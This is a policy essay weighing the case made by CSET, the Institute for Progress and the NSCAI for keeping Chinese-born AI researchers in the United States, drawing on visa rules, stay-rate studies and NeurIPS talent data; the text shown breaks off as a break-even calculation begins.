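# The Case for Keeping Chinese-Born AI Researchers in the United States: CSET, the Institute for Progress and the NSCAI

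## Who argues for keeping Chinese-born AI researchers, and against what?

Most of the people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States come from abroad, and China is one of the most common countries of origin, according to research cited by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Since about 2018, American politicians have argued over whether to keep admitting Chinese researchers. Some, mostly Republicans, want to keep Chinese nationals out of advanced technical study, and sometimes out of technical work, because part of what they learn reaches the Chinese state and its army. Others answer that this would weaken the United States.

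Much of the case for openness comes from three organisations. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary body that advised Congress and the president. The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. All three accept that China acquires American technology on a large scale, partly by theft.

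### The proposals they oppose

The first Trump administration came close to a complete ban on Chinese students. In December 2017 the White House wrote in its National Security Strategy that it would consider restrictions on foreign students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) from "designated countries". In October 2018 the Financial Times reported that Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, had urged him that year to end student visas for all Chinese nationals. Miller's main argument was espionage, but according to Inside Higher Ed's summary of the report, he also expected the ban to hurt elite universities where staff and students had criticised Trump. Meyer (2018), in *Trump Aides Reportedly Pushed to Ban Chinese Students*, recalls that a few months earlier Trump had reportedly told a group of executives that "almost every student that comes over to this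 country is a spy".

Terry Branstad, the US ambassador to China, successfully opposed the plan to end visas for Chinese students, according to The New Republic's *The Trump administration contemplated ending visas to Chinese students*. Zwetsloot (2020), in *US–China STEM Talent “Decoupling”*, writes that the decision followed an Oval Office meeting and was made because a ban would cost American higher education too much. University finances, and to some extent diplomacy, seem to have mattered more than any worry about losing researchers.

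In the Senate, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then sought a ban on Chinese students in STEM alone. Cotton's bill would have shut out every Chinese graduate student in those fields, about 76,000 people enrolled in 2018 by Zwetsloot's figures. Chinese nationals could still have come to study the humanities. Congress did not pass the bill. In June 2026, Cotton and Senator Mike Lee asked the Energy Secretary to curb Chinese nationals' access to the national laboratories, as IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports, and they have introduced a bill to restrict that access.

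A month later, Representative Anna Paulina Luna revived something like Miller's plan. She asked the Secretary of State to suspend and cancel all student visas held by Chinese nationals, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman seeks revocation of Chinese student visas* (2026). Her stated reason was Chinese interference in American elections, which arguments about research talent don't directly address.

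The advocates do not oppose every restriction. Most of their case depends on the distinction between broad and targeted restrictions in Zwetsloot's 2020 paper. He calls a restriction broad if it picks out Chinese students or researchers by general characteristics such as degree level or field of study. A restriction on all doctoral students in computer science would be broad. A targeted restriction is based on specific risk factors or a narrow technological capability. He also describes three degrees of severity in visa policy. Officials can examine each applicant more strictly, automatically refuse people with a certain background, or stop issuing visas to Chinese students and researchers altogether.

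The middle course, a rule against applicants with links to China's military, looks targeted but could be broad in practice. Zwetsloot notes that a loose enough definition of a military contribution would cover nearly all of China's elite universities.

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from two of its most advanced models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). It applied to only two products but to most of the world's population, and it did not single out China. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted them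 on June 30 (Brittany Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

### The three advocates and their texts

The newly founded CSET published its first report on the subject, *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector*, in September 2019. The report covers foreign talent as a whole, and in it CSET warned that restrictive immigration policies threatened the country's ability to recruit and keep such talent. *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, by Remco Zwetsloot, James Dunham, Zachary Arnold and Tina Huang, followed in December. It also covers international graduates in general, but breaks some results down by country. CSET found Chinese graduates among those most likely to stay, and told policymakers to address security concerns without "broad and potentially counterproductive restrictions".

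Zwetsloot's 2020 paper, which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory commissioned, focuses on Chinese students and researchers. He concludes that large reductions in their number are "at present, unlikely to be in the US national interest", but says he might think differently if far fewer of them stayed after their degrees. He also wants the United States to train more of its own people and recruit from more countries, so that it never depends on Chinese talent.

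In 2021 Zwetsloot and Arnold made the argument for a wider public in an article available on CSET's website. They wrote that sending Chinese students away is "exactly the wrong way" to protect America's technological lead. They grant that Beijing breaks laws to get technology and that a few students help it, and they would refuse visas to people close to the Chinese military. However, they drop the condition about stay rates and simply report that the rates have not fallen.

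Zwetsloot (2021) returned to the subject of foreign talent in general that October, in *Winning the Tech Talent Competition*. The paper describes China mainly as a rival that trains far more scientists than the United States but attracts far fewer from other countries. In 2022, Dunham, Zwetsloot and Jack Corrigan published the CSET study of long-term stay rates that much of the later debate draws on.

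A 2018 defense bill created the NSCAI (The Washington Times, 2021). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was his deputy. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021. Nearly all the immigration proposals in the report's chapter of detailed recommendations, *The Talent Competition* (NSCAI, 2021), are for foreigners of any nationality. The boldest would give a green card (permanent residence) to everyone who earns a STEM doctorate at an accredited American university, has a job offer in the field and passes a security check.

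The commission's strategic argument about China was that if more Chinese researchers leave for the United States, Beijing must either accept the loss or forbid its own people to go. An article on the report, which CSET also carries, quotes this passage and the commissioners' view that restricting immigration is "far too blunt a tool" against technology transfer. It also reports that Schmidt, a member of the commission, told a congressional hearing that Chinese researchers were the leading authors on the key AI papers and that getting rid of them all would hurt America's position. But the NSCAI also asked for stronger visa vetting and for rules against people with ties to foreign militaries or intelligence services, according to a summary by the Foundation for American Innovation.

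IFP's texts came later and say relatively little about Chinese nationals. Jeremy Neufeld, who leads its immigration work, argued in March 2022 that STEM immigration is critical to national security. He developed the point in a 2024 essay for the journal *Asia Policy*, *The Immigration Advantage in the U.S.-China Strategic Contest for STEM Talent*, where the advantage is the ability to recruit from the whole world. He writes that Chinese applicants, like Indians, wait too long for green cards and are losing interest in coming. Neufeld calls Chinese espionage a serious risk and wants better vetting and counter-espionage. He cites a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the government, which found that the benefits of keeping foreign STEM talent, from all countries, far outweigh the costs.

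The Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) likewise makes no separate case for Chinese nationals already in the country in its eleven recommendations. It mentions staff of Chinese AI laboratories once, as people the Defense Department might try to poach. Its evidence is about immigrants in general, and some of it has little to do with China. For example, two thirds of the most promising American AI start-ups of 2019 had an immigrant founder, but the most common countries of origin were India and Israel.

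These are not three independent findings, since thirteen of the fifteen notes to IFP's recommendations refer to CSET reports, and Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, sat on the NSCAI. All three argue that the United States gains from foreign researchers. The more specific claim that it gains from Chinese researchers, even after accounting for technology transfer, rests mostly on work by Zwetsloot and his colleagues at CSET.

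### Birthplace, citizenship and first degree

Both sides use "Chinese" for groups of people that only partly overlap. For example, a researcher might be born in Wuhan, earn her first degree there and move to the United States for a doctorate in machine learning. She will always be Chinese-born, but she will stop being a Chinese national if she becomes an American citizen, because China does not recognise dual citizenship. Researchers' birthplaces are seldom known, so many talent studies classify people by the country of their first degree and would count her as being of Chinese origin even after she changed citizenship.

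The rules that apply to a Chinese-born researcher depend on her citizenship, place of birth and immigration status. The visa bans that Miller and Cotton wanted would apply to Chinese citizens who need a visa, while the queue for a green card depends on place of birth. Export law also depends on whether she is in the country temporarily. Giving controlled technical information to a temporary resident legally counts as an export to her country (a "deemed export"), even if nothing leaves the building. University research meant for publication is exempt, so the rule matters little while she is a student but may matter a good deal once she joins a company. It stops applying to her when she gets a green card, even though she is still a Chinese national. Neufeld's 2024 essay notes that she is not eligible for a security clearance until she naturalises.

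The advocates do not always distinguish birthplace from nationality or place of education. The article on the NSCAI report says Cotton proposed barring "Chinese-born" researchers, but Cotton spoke of Chinese nationals, which would not include a naturalised American born in Beijing. Zwetsloot and Arnold write that three quarters of the top "Chinese-born" AI researchers worked outside China in 2019. The figure appears to come from a study that Zwetsloot had described a year earlier as counting people with undergraduate degrees from China.

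They name Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet database that helped to set off the AI boom of the 2010s, among the Chinese-born researchers from whom the United States has gained. Li came to New Jersey as a teenager and earned her first degree at Princeton. A study that classified researchers by their first degrees would not count her as Chinese, and a ban on Chinese graduate students would not have kept her out. Her career is good evidence for immigration, but we can learn little from it about student visas.

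### From student visa to green card

The researcher from Wuhan would probably enter on an F-1 student visa. Education is the main way the United States recruits foreign talent. Neufeld (2025) reports in *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy* that about half of foreign graduates take up Optional Practical Training (OPT). Under that year's rules, OPT would let her work on the student visa for a year, or for three years after a STEM degree, and she would have to find another status in that time or leave.

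Usually this means an H-1B, a work visa for which the employer applies. It lasts three years and can be renewed once. Companies are limited to a total of 85,000 new H-1Bs a year, 20,000 of which are for people with American master's degrees or higher. In the spring of 2025 employers registered for more than 358,000, so the government held a lottery. Universities and nonprofit research institutes are exempt from the limit, which gives a graduate who loses the lottery a strong reason to stay in academia even if she would rather work elsewhere. An accomplished researcher may instead qualify for the O-1A, a visa for "extraordinary ability" that has no annual limit and goes to about 10,000 people a year.

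None of these visas lets her stay permanently. For that she needs a green card, and those are much more limited. The government issues about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year. Spouses and children count towards the total, and some of the cards go to investors and religious workers. That leaves roughly 60,000 for people chosen for their skills or jobs, and there is a backlog of more than a million approved petitions.

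How long a researcher waits for a green card depends on where she was born. People born in any one country can receive no more than 7 percent of the green cards issued in a year, unless applicants from other countries leave some unused. For employment-based green cards, the limit is about 9,800 per country, including family members, and it is the same for Iceland as for India. Applicants from India and China far exceed that limit every year, and those left over join a backlog. Neufeld puts the expected wait for Indians with advanced degrees at more than a hundred years, and Chinese applicants face the next longest. He writes of "nationals", but the law goes by country of birth, so a researcher born in Wuhan who has become a Canadian citizen still waits in the Chinese queue.

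A researcher waiting for a green card can extend her H-1B year by year once her petition is approved, but changing jobs is hard and founding a company is harder. If her child is not a US citizen and turns 21 before the green card arrives, the child loses the right to stay as a dependant.

Congress set most of these limits in 1990, without considering China as a technology rival. Recent pressure on the route has also come from people concerned about jobs or visa fraud. In June 2026, Senator Rick Scott announced a bill to abolish OPT, according to Mitchell's *Scott Moves to End DHS Incentives for Hiring Foreign Grads* (2026). In July, the administration said it would end a 1978 policy that let foreign students remain for as long as their studies lasted, and would tighten the length of their stay, as China Daily's *White House tightens rules for visa holders* (2026) reports. These measures are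 not confined to Chinese nationals, but they would make it harder for Chinese graduates to remain long enough to reach the green-card queue.

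## How many Chinese AI researchers stay, and is that changing?

Despite the lotteries and queues, most Chinese nationals who earn a doctorate in AI at an American university have stayed in the United States. Researchers usually measure this with a stay rate, the share of foreign graduates who still live in the country a given number of years after their degree. The advocates rely heavily on stay rates, and Zwetsloot's 2020 conclusion depends on them.

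### Graduates of the 2010s

CSET's December 2019 study is the usual baseline. It used career data on 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of American universities and 43,000 immigration records of AI professionals. About 90 percent of the foreign graduates took a job in the United States, and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years. The five-year figure was 91 percent for Chinese graduates, according to a *Foreign Policy* article that CSET quotes, and around 75 percent for Europeans. Of the graduates who left, fewer than one in five went to China, and most went to friendly countries such as Britain, Canada and South Korea.

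These numbers describe people who had finished their doctorates by 2014, early enough to have stayed five years by 2019. They had probably started when China offered few places to do leading AI research. The numbers also leave out most foreign students. American universities were producing about 44,000 foreign master's graduates a year in AI-related fields but only 3,000 foreign PhDs, and CSET knew of no survey or other source that tracked what the master's graduates did next.

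A five-year stay rate also misses people who leave later. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the addresses on later publications to track people who earned STEM doctorates in the United States between 1980 and 2019. About 10 percent had left after five years and 25 percent after fifteen. In AI, the fifteen-year figure was between 20 and 30 percent. These rates include Americans, so they understate how many foreign graduates leave. Across all fields, the share of graduates who leave within fifteen years is about half the share who are foreign, so if every leaver were foreign, about half of the foreign graduates would have left by then. The real proportion is somewhat lower because some Americans leave too. The data cannot show whether people who stopped publishing stayed or left.

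Shvadron and colleagues also point out a weakness in the government survey behind most long-term stay rates, including those in CSET's 2022 study. Each round reaches about a tenth of past graduates, and those living abroad are less likely to be in the sample or to reply, which could make stay rates look too high. But the emigration rates they calculate from publications roughly agree with the survey, so the error is probably not large.

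CSET also surveyed 254 people with recent doctorates from leading American AI programmes about their plans (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020, *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*). Of the 43 who worked abroad, half gave family as a main reason for leaving, 35 percent mentioned research opportunities and 23 percent immigration problems. Among foreigners who had stayed, 60 percent had had serious difficulties with the immigration system, and more than three quarters of those said the difficulties made them more likely to leave. Easier immigration would presumably keep some of these people, but it would do little to keep someone who goes home to look after a parent.

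In the survey, 86 percent of respondents said they were "not at all likely" ever to move to China, but most respondents were American citizens. Only 21 had been born in China, and 15 of those saw some chance of going back at some point, a result that Aiken and colleagues put in an endnote. Twenty-one people is too small a group to support firm conclusions, and "some chance" over a whole career is a weak statement of intent. Still, the survey probably missed many who had already returned. Only 11 percent of the people contacted replied, and 17 percent of the graduates for whom the team could find no working email address were in China, compared with 1 percent of those with a working address.

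### The people who were already there in 2019

CSET collected its data before the pandemic and before relations between the United States and China got much worse. In another survey in 2021, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Many observers expected the researchers to return to China.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 researchers who had a first degree from China and were at American institutions in 2019. These were all the researchers who fit that description in a sample of 675 whose papers had been accepted that year by NeurIPS, perhaps the most prestigious AI conference. The Paulson Institute, a think tank, had drawn the sample for an earlier study. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to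 Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries.

If we treat the sample of a hundred as a random draw from all such researchers, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 79 to 92 percent for the share who stayed and about 6 to 17 percent for the share who went to China. So there was no mass return, but the stay rate could have fallen several points below CSET's figure without this sample showing it.

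The two studies also track different groups. CSET followed people from graduation, while Sheehan and Zhuang started with whoever was in the United States in 2019. Their group would include professors who had settled there long before and exclude anyone who had already gone back to China, so we should expect more of them to stay than new graduates. Forty of the 87 are now professors, and 41 work for American companies, more than half of them at large ones such as Google, Meta and Nvidia.

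Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading positions at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. The best known is Yang Zhilin, who earned his bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was the lead author of widely cited papers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI in China. By late 2025 the company had raised more than a billion dollars, and many American start-ups were building products on Chinese models that anyone can download, including Moonshot's Kimi models.

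A stay rate counts Yang the same as a researcher who goes home and never publishes again. His case suggests that losing 10 percent of the people could mean losing well over 10 percent of what they would have achieved. But the 87 may include people just as important, and nobody has compared the two groups' work. There are newer cases too, though a few famous ones can't establish a departure rate. Yao Shunyu, for example, left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent and became its chief AI scientist, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

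### More of the new researchers remain in China

In September 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published a much larger study, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* In it, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced 10,280 NeurIPS 2025 authors, about 40 percent of the total. They continued the Paulson Institute's series, which also uses first degrees to identify where researchers come from, so we can compare their results with those for 2019 and 2022.

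| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authors: working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| All authors: working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| All authors: of Chinese origin | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin authors: working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| Authors working in the United States: of Chinese origin | 27% | 38% | about 42% |

The last row may look odd because a growing majority of Chinese-origin researchers work in China, yet they also make up a growing share of the American workforce. Ma has presented their growing share in the United States as a surprise, given the political tension and tighter visa rules.

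The arithmetic makes it less surprising. In 2022, 46 of every 100 authors worked in the United States, and 38 percent of those were of Chinese origin, which comes to about 18 people. In 2025 it was about 42 percent of 34, or 14 people. So Chinese-origin researchers in the United States became a smaller part of the world's total. Everyone else in the United States shrank faster, from about 29 people in every 100 to 20, and that is why the Chinese share of the American workforce went up. (The 42 percent is itself an estimate. It adds the four-point rise that the Carnegie Endowment reports to the Paulson Institute's figure for 2022.)

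This is also compatible with the 87 out of 100. Someone who came from China in 2012 and now works at Google counts as a stayer every year. The change is mostly among younger people. A student from Wuhan who does her first degree, her doctorate and her first job in China isn't counted in an American stay rate at all, so the rate could stay at 90 percent while the number of people it applies to fell.

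The proportion of China's best AI researchers who end up in the United States has fairly clearly fallen. The number who come may plausibly have fallen too, but this is unproven because none of these studies counts arrivals. NeurIPS has grown quickly, with 38 percent more submissions in 2025 than the year before, so there may well be more Chinese-origin authors in the United States than in 2022, even though they are a smaller share. The rise from 57 to 69 percent could also come partly from the growth of Chinese universities and companies, which now employ many people who write papers good enough for NeurIPS, including some who would never have thought of emigrating.

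The sampling also changed, from a small random sample in the 2022 edition to career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the site where they submit papers. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the study's authors processed these histories with AI tools and had people check the results. With 10,000 people, chance errors are tiny, but the 60 percent of authors left out may differ from the rest, for example if researchers in one country fill in their profiles more carefully. Sheehan and Zhuang also give different figures for 2022, with 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China instead of 46 and 27.

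I doubt that any of this could produce the whole shift, which is large and was already under way between 2019 and 2022. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that The Economist's separate count of NeurIPS authors also found that about half began their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019.

The Carnegie Endowment study gives two likely reasons why more people remain in China: AI jobs are easier to find there, and American visas are harder to get, especially since a 2020 proclamation against some Chinese graduate students. It does not test how much each reason matters. Ma says that pay in China is now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society disagrees, saying that Silicon Valley pay packages are often two or three times as large, but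 she adds that ambitious scientists can now do leading work in either country.

Chinese researchers in the United States often talk about visas. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that many are afraid to travel because officials might not let them back in. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, told Nikkei Asia that they could work at the frontier of AI in China too. Since September 15, 2026, Beijing has also limited foreign travel by people who break its export controls.

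### Thirty to one

Press reports have made one number from the 2026 study sound like good news for Washington, and readers could easily conclude from them that hardly any Chinese AI researchers go back. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, only one in China had made "the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) went further, reporting that one researcher moved from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America.

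The ratio compares Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States with American-origin researchers who work in China, so it doesn't measure how many researchers return to China. Origin here means the country of a researcher's first degree. Yang Zhilin, who took his first degree in China and works there, is in neither group. A Chinese national who took her first degree at Princeton and then went home would count as an American-origin researcher in China.

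In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1. The drop probably means little, since the earlier sample was small and can't have included more than a few Americans in China. The study also reports a US "net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025. This is the number of foreign-origin researchers in the American part of the sample minus the number of American-origin researchers working abroad, regardless of when they moved, so it doesn't measure a single year's migration.

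### DeepSeek and the returnees

The strongest claims about return come from two studies of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model shook American markets in January 2025. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to look up the researchers who wrote the company's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201 people. Of these, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions and 49 had been at an American one, 31 of them for only one year. Zegart and Johnston concluded that the United States trains such people and then fails to keep them.

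Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, covers seven papers and 356 authors. Among the 271 with known affiliations, 53.5 percent had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had some American affiliation, most of whom are now in China. Of the 13 who had spent five years or more in the United States, most had gone back. Length of stay did not predict whether a researcher returned.

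We can't calculate a stay rate from this study of DeepSeek's authors. People who trained in the United States and stayed there mostly don't write DeepSeek's papers, so the study would find many returnees even if returning is rare. The finding about length of stay has the same problem, and it also depends on only 13 people who stayed for a long time.

Some of the career histories are also doubtful. The American institutions in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Texas and the drug company Pfizer, which are unlikely affiliations for DeepSeek's engineers. OpenAlex has probably mixed up some people who share a name. If so, fewer of the researchers have American experience than the studies suggest. The studies may also miss some American experience, because a researcher who took an American master's degree without publishing anything would appear never to have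 left China.

The DeepSeek studies better support a different conclusion, that China can now staff a leading AI company largely with people it trained itself. That fits the NeurIPS figures. Name mix-ups of this kind would understate the share of purely Chinese careers.

Outside AI, more Chinese scientists seem to be going home. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) cites a Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars, in which the number of scientists returning to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The study counts ethnically Chinese scientists who returned from any country, not just the United States. It also reports a count rather than a rate, and the number of Chinese scientists abroad will have grown a lot in those years. It ends before Trump's second term, which Yisu Zhou of Duke Kunshan University believes has sped up the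 departures. More than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists left American posts for China in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

A biologist who loses a federal grant may have few alternatives in the United States, but AI researchers may have more, since many of those Sheehan and Zhuang traced had moved from universities into companies. Lee worries more about the supply of new researchers than about departures. If fewer top students come for doctorates, fewer will stay afterwards, and American universities will lose their usual way of replacing researchers who retire or leave.

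### First degrees and unpublished careers

Sheehan and Zhuang call the country of a researcher's first degree "a rough proxy" for country of origin, and CSET's 2020 survey gives some idea of the error. Of its 254 respondents, 112 were born outside the United States but only 97 took their first degree outside it. A study like the Carnegie Endowment's would therefore count at least 15 of the foreign-born respondents, more than one in eight, as American. That figure covers all nationalities, and the error for Chinese researchers could be larger or smaller.

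A more serious gap concerns the companies that train the most capable models. These companies publish only part of their work, and many of their engineers never write a conference paper. The few figures on their staff vary widely. The Economist found that 15 percent of the people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by Ma. The same summary mentions a leaked list on which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China.

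About 42 percent of NeurIPS authors in the United States have a first degree from China. The GPT-5 figure is far lower, even though it counts people with any Chinese degree. Conference authors are therefore a poor guide to who works at a particular frontier company, and may be an equally poor guide to who leaves one. The stay rates above would not change if an OpenAI engineer who had never published moved to Shanghai.

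## Would broad restrictions hurt the United States more than China?

Because stay rates are high, a ban on Chinese students would deprive the United States of many researchers it would otherwise keep. Zwetsloot argues in his 2020 paper that even someone who sees the rivalry as zero-sum should ask whether a restriction would hurt China more than the United States. He thinks broad restrictions fail this test in most plausible scenarios. His 2021 article with Arnold for CSET reaches the same conclusion. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, restates it for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy.

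The argument has four premises: the United States gains research from Chinese students, China loses its best people, a ban would stop little technology transfer, and very few of the students are spies.

### Research and crowding out

About 16 percent of STEM graduate students at American universities were Chinese in 2018, and they seem to be unusually good. Zwetsloot cites a study which found that Chinese doctoral students did better work than those from any other country. They performed about as well as the Americans who win the National Science Foundation's doctoral fellowships, probably because most come from a few very selective Chinese universities.

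Economists have found that American multinationals that can't hire enough skilled people at home move research abroad, including to China. A good supply of researchers in the United States gives them less reason to do that, and it leaves more Americans free for government jobs that require a security clearance. Both benefits depend on a shortage of skilled people, and Zwetsloot finds good evidence of one in AI but not in many of the life sciences.

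One objection is that Chinese students may crowd out Americans. If an equally able American would otherwise have taken a Chinese student's place, the United States gains nothing from admitting the Chinese student. Crowding out can happen directly, when a department has a fixed number of places, or indirectly, when foreign graduates hold down pay and fewer Americans choose the field as a result.

The evidence on whether foreign students crowd out Americans differs by level of study. Foreign bachelor's and master's students mostly pay their own way, and their fees let universities expand and admit more Americans. Universities and federal grants, by contrast, support 91 percent of doctoral students in STEM, and Harvard has said that it spends about $20 million a year on its Chinese doctoral students. Universities can't easily add doctoral or postdoctoral places, so crowding out is most likely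 at those levels, but economists disagree about whether it happens. Many able Americans prefer law or business and might not take the places if they became free.

This is awkward for the advocates, because their best evidence on research quality and stay rates is about doctoral students. A university could also fill a Chinese student's place with someone from India or Europe. A ban would then lose the United States only the difference between what the two students would contribute, which may be much less than the work of a whole career.

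### What China loses and what it gets back

Chinese officials have complained about brain drain for decades. In 2013 the head of the Communist Party's group for coordinating talent policy said that China lost more top talent than any other country. The government has since offered more scholarships that oblige students to return to China. Zwetsloot and Arnold infer that Beijing is unhappy with the present arrangement and would welcome a broad American ban.

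But Beijing also chose this arrangement. When party leaders argued in the 1980s over whether to let so many people leave, the general secretary said that China was "storing brainpower overseas" for later use, and his side won. The government then built programmes to use that talent without requiring anyone to move home for good. Under its "two bases" policy, a professor can keep a post in the United States and spend the summers working in China, and a stay rate would still count her as an American gain.

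A small number of full-time returnees can also matter a lot, as Yang Zhilin's career suggests. Pan Jianwei, who leads China's quantum research, has described sending students to the best foreign groups to learn techniques that China lacked. About a dozen returned around the same time in 2008. Zwetsloot accepts that a few people are enough when one insight or skill makes an important capability possible. He also cites studies that found returnees were weaker on average than those who stayed abroad, although the data were old and covered only a few programmes.

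*Beat China*, from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2021), also quotes Chinese strategists, who fear a "high-tech blockade." It proposes a "research blockade" of American universities and laboratories. China would then have to pay for more basic research itself and would have less to spend on applying it or on missiles. Beijing can dislike losing its scientists and also dread losing access to American laboratories, so its complaints don't show which loss would be greater.

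China also has more places to do leading AI research than it had in 2020. An American ban would therefore help China more than it would have then, because students whom the United States turned away would be more productive at home. China also depends less on what its students learn abroad as a result. Simon warns that restrictions speed up this move towards self-sufficiency, but he sees the damage to America's own research system as the more immediate danger.

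### Other routes for technology

A ban would stop only the technology transfer that depends on Chinese people being in the United States. Universities publish most of their research. To get what they don't publish, China prefers hacking to human agents when it has the choice, according to an assessment Zwetsloot cites. Hackers linked to the Chinese Communist Party have broken into more than two dozen American universities and medical research centres. Neufeld reports that the Institute for Defense Analyses also found cybercrime to be the main means of stealing American trade secrets.

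AI companies have since had to deal with another route, distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the hawkish America First Policy Institute, calls this the highest-profile method China uses to steal American AI. The method requires no Chinese employee or student in the United States. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate that the leading companies had had mixed success in detecting and preventing misuse of their models.

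Students could also go to Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan or South Korea, which all take many Chinese students, or to Germany, where Pan trained. Zwetsloot expects these countries to compete for anyone the United States rejects, unless Washington first persuades them not to. The transfer would continue, and the United States would lose the researchers.

Zwetsloot and Arnold apply this point a little too broadly. They write that driving students away could "supercharge" China's progress, but a student who moves to Toronto instead of Boston does not have that effect. Students add to China's strength only if they stay there or return, and the argument about displacement applies only to those who go to other countries. The United States loses both groups, but the size of China's gain depends on the share of students in each, which neither text estimates.

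The best reply to the premise is that some knowledge moves only with people. Tacit knowledge, such as how to run a difficult laboratory technique, comes from practice beside someone who already has it, so hackers can't download it. So many Chinese scientists have gone home from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, that people in China speak of a "Los Alamos club". Zwetsloot thinks they probably took back important tacit knowledge about nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them.

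He concedes that stopping such transfers could be significant in fields that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, but he doesn't say whether AI is one of them. A student can learn most published methods from papers and code, but the experience of training a very large model is harder to write down, and people get it mainly inside a few companies.

### One in a thousand

Zwetsloot and Arnold cite an estimate by Bill Evanina, a former head of US counterintelligence, that perhaps one in a thousand Chinese STEM students and scholars is a bad actor. They don't explain how he arrived at it. Cotton's report counters that 90 percent of the Justice Department's cases of economic espionage for a foreign state from 2011 to 2018 concerned China. That figure shows which state spies most but gives almost no information about what share of Chinese students spy, which could be tiny even if every case concerned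 China.

Cotton makes a better argument, that a low share of guilty students doesn't help if nobody can identify them. He grants in his report that many Chinese STEM students have no part in spying but says it is "often impossible to distinguish honest students from spies". He would therefore bar Chinese graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from STEM fields with sensitive technology. He also said Chinese students were welcome to study Shakespeare but "don't need to learn quantum computing and artificial intelligence from America" (quoted in Foreign Policy, 2020).

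Fishman, a legal fellow at the Center for Immigration Studies, which wants less immigration, argued in 2022 that there were too many Chinese students and exchange visitors for the government to vet in any depth. In 2019, the students received about 108,000 visas and the exchange visitors another 50,000. A consular interview lasts a few minutes. Fishman concludes that a blanket ban "might be the only effective alternative", at least in STEM, as long as China treats the United States as an enemy.

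Even perfect vetting would fail in some cases, because a student may be honest when she applies. Fishman quotes an FBI official who told the Senate that foreign intelligence services often let students get on with their work and approach them when they go home, for a holiday or for good. The Chinese state can also pressure their relatives. In January 2026, Cotton and ten other Republican senators asked the Energy Secretary to remove Chinese nationals from the national laboratories (The Washington Times, 2026). Senators argue that proper vetting is insufficient because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services and because of intimidation abroad (New Kerala, 2026). About 3,200 Chinese nationals received clearance to work at the laboratories in the 2024 fiscal year.

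Coercion is the hardest objection for the advocates to answer, because Beijing could raise the share of bad actors among the students by putting pressure on more of them. But that pressure is weaker against someone whose family has moved with her, and an offer of money can work on anyone. One of the main cases in Cotton's own report is Charles Lieber, an American chemist at Harvard whom prosecutors accused of hiding that a Chinese university paid him.

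Neufeld reports that the Institute for Defense Analyses found no evidence that foreign-born STEM workers were more likely than native-born Americans to spy on weapons systems. This finding is less reassuring about Chinese doctoral students, who are not citizens and have not passed a background check. Most foreign-born people who work on weapons have done both, because the work usually requires a clearance.

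### A break-even calculation

None of the advocates' texts puts these premises together in numbers. A simple calculation shows which ones matter most, though the figures are illustrative.

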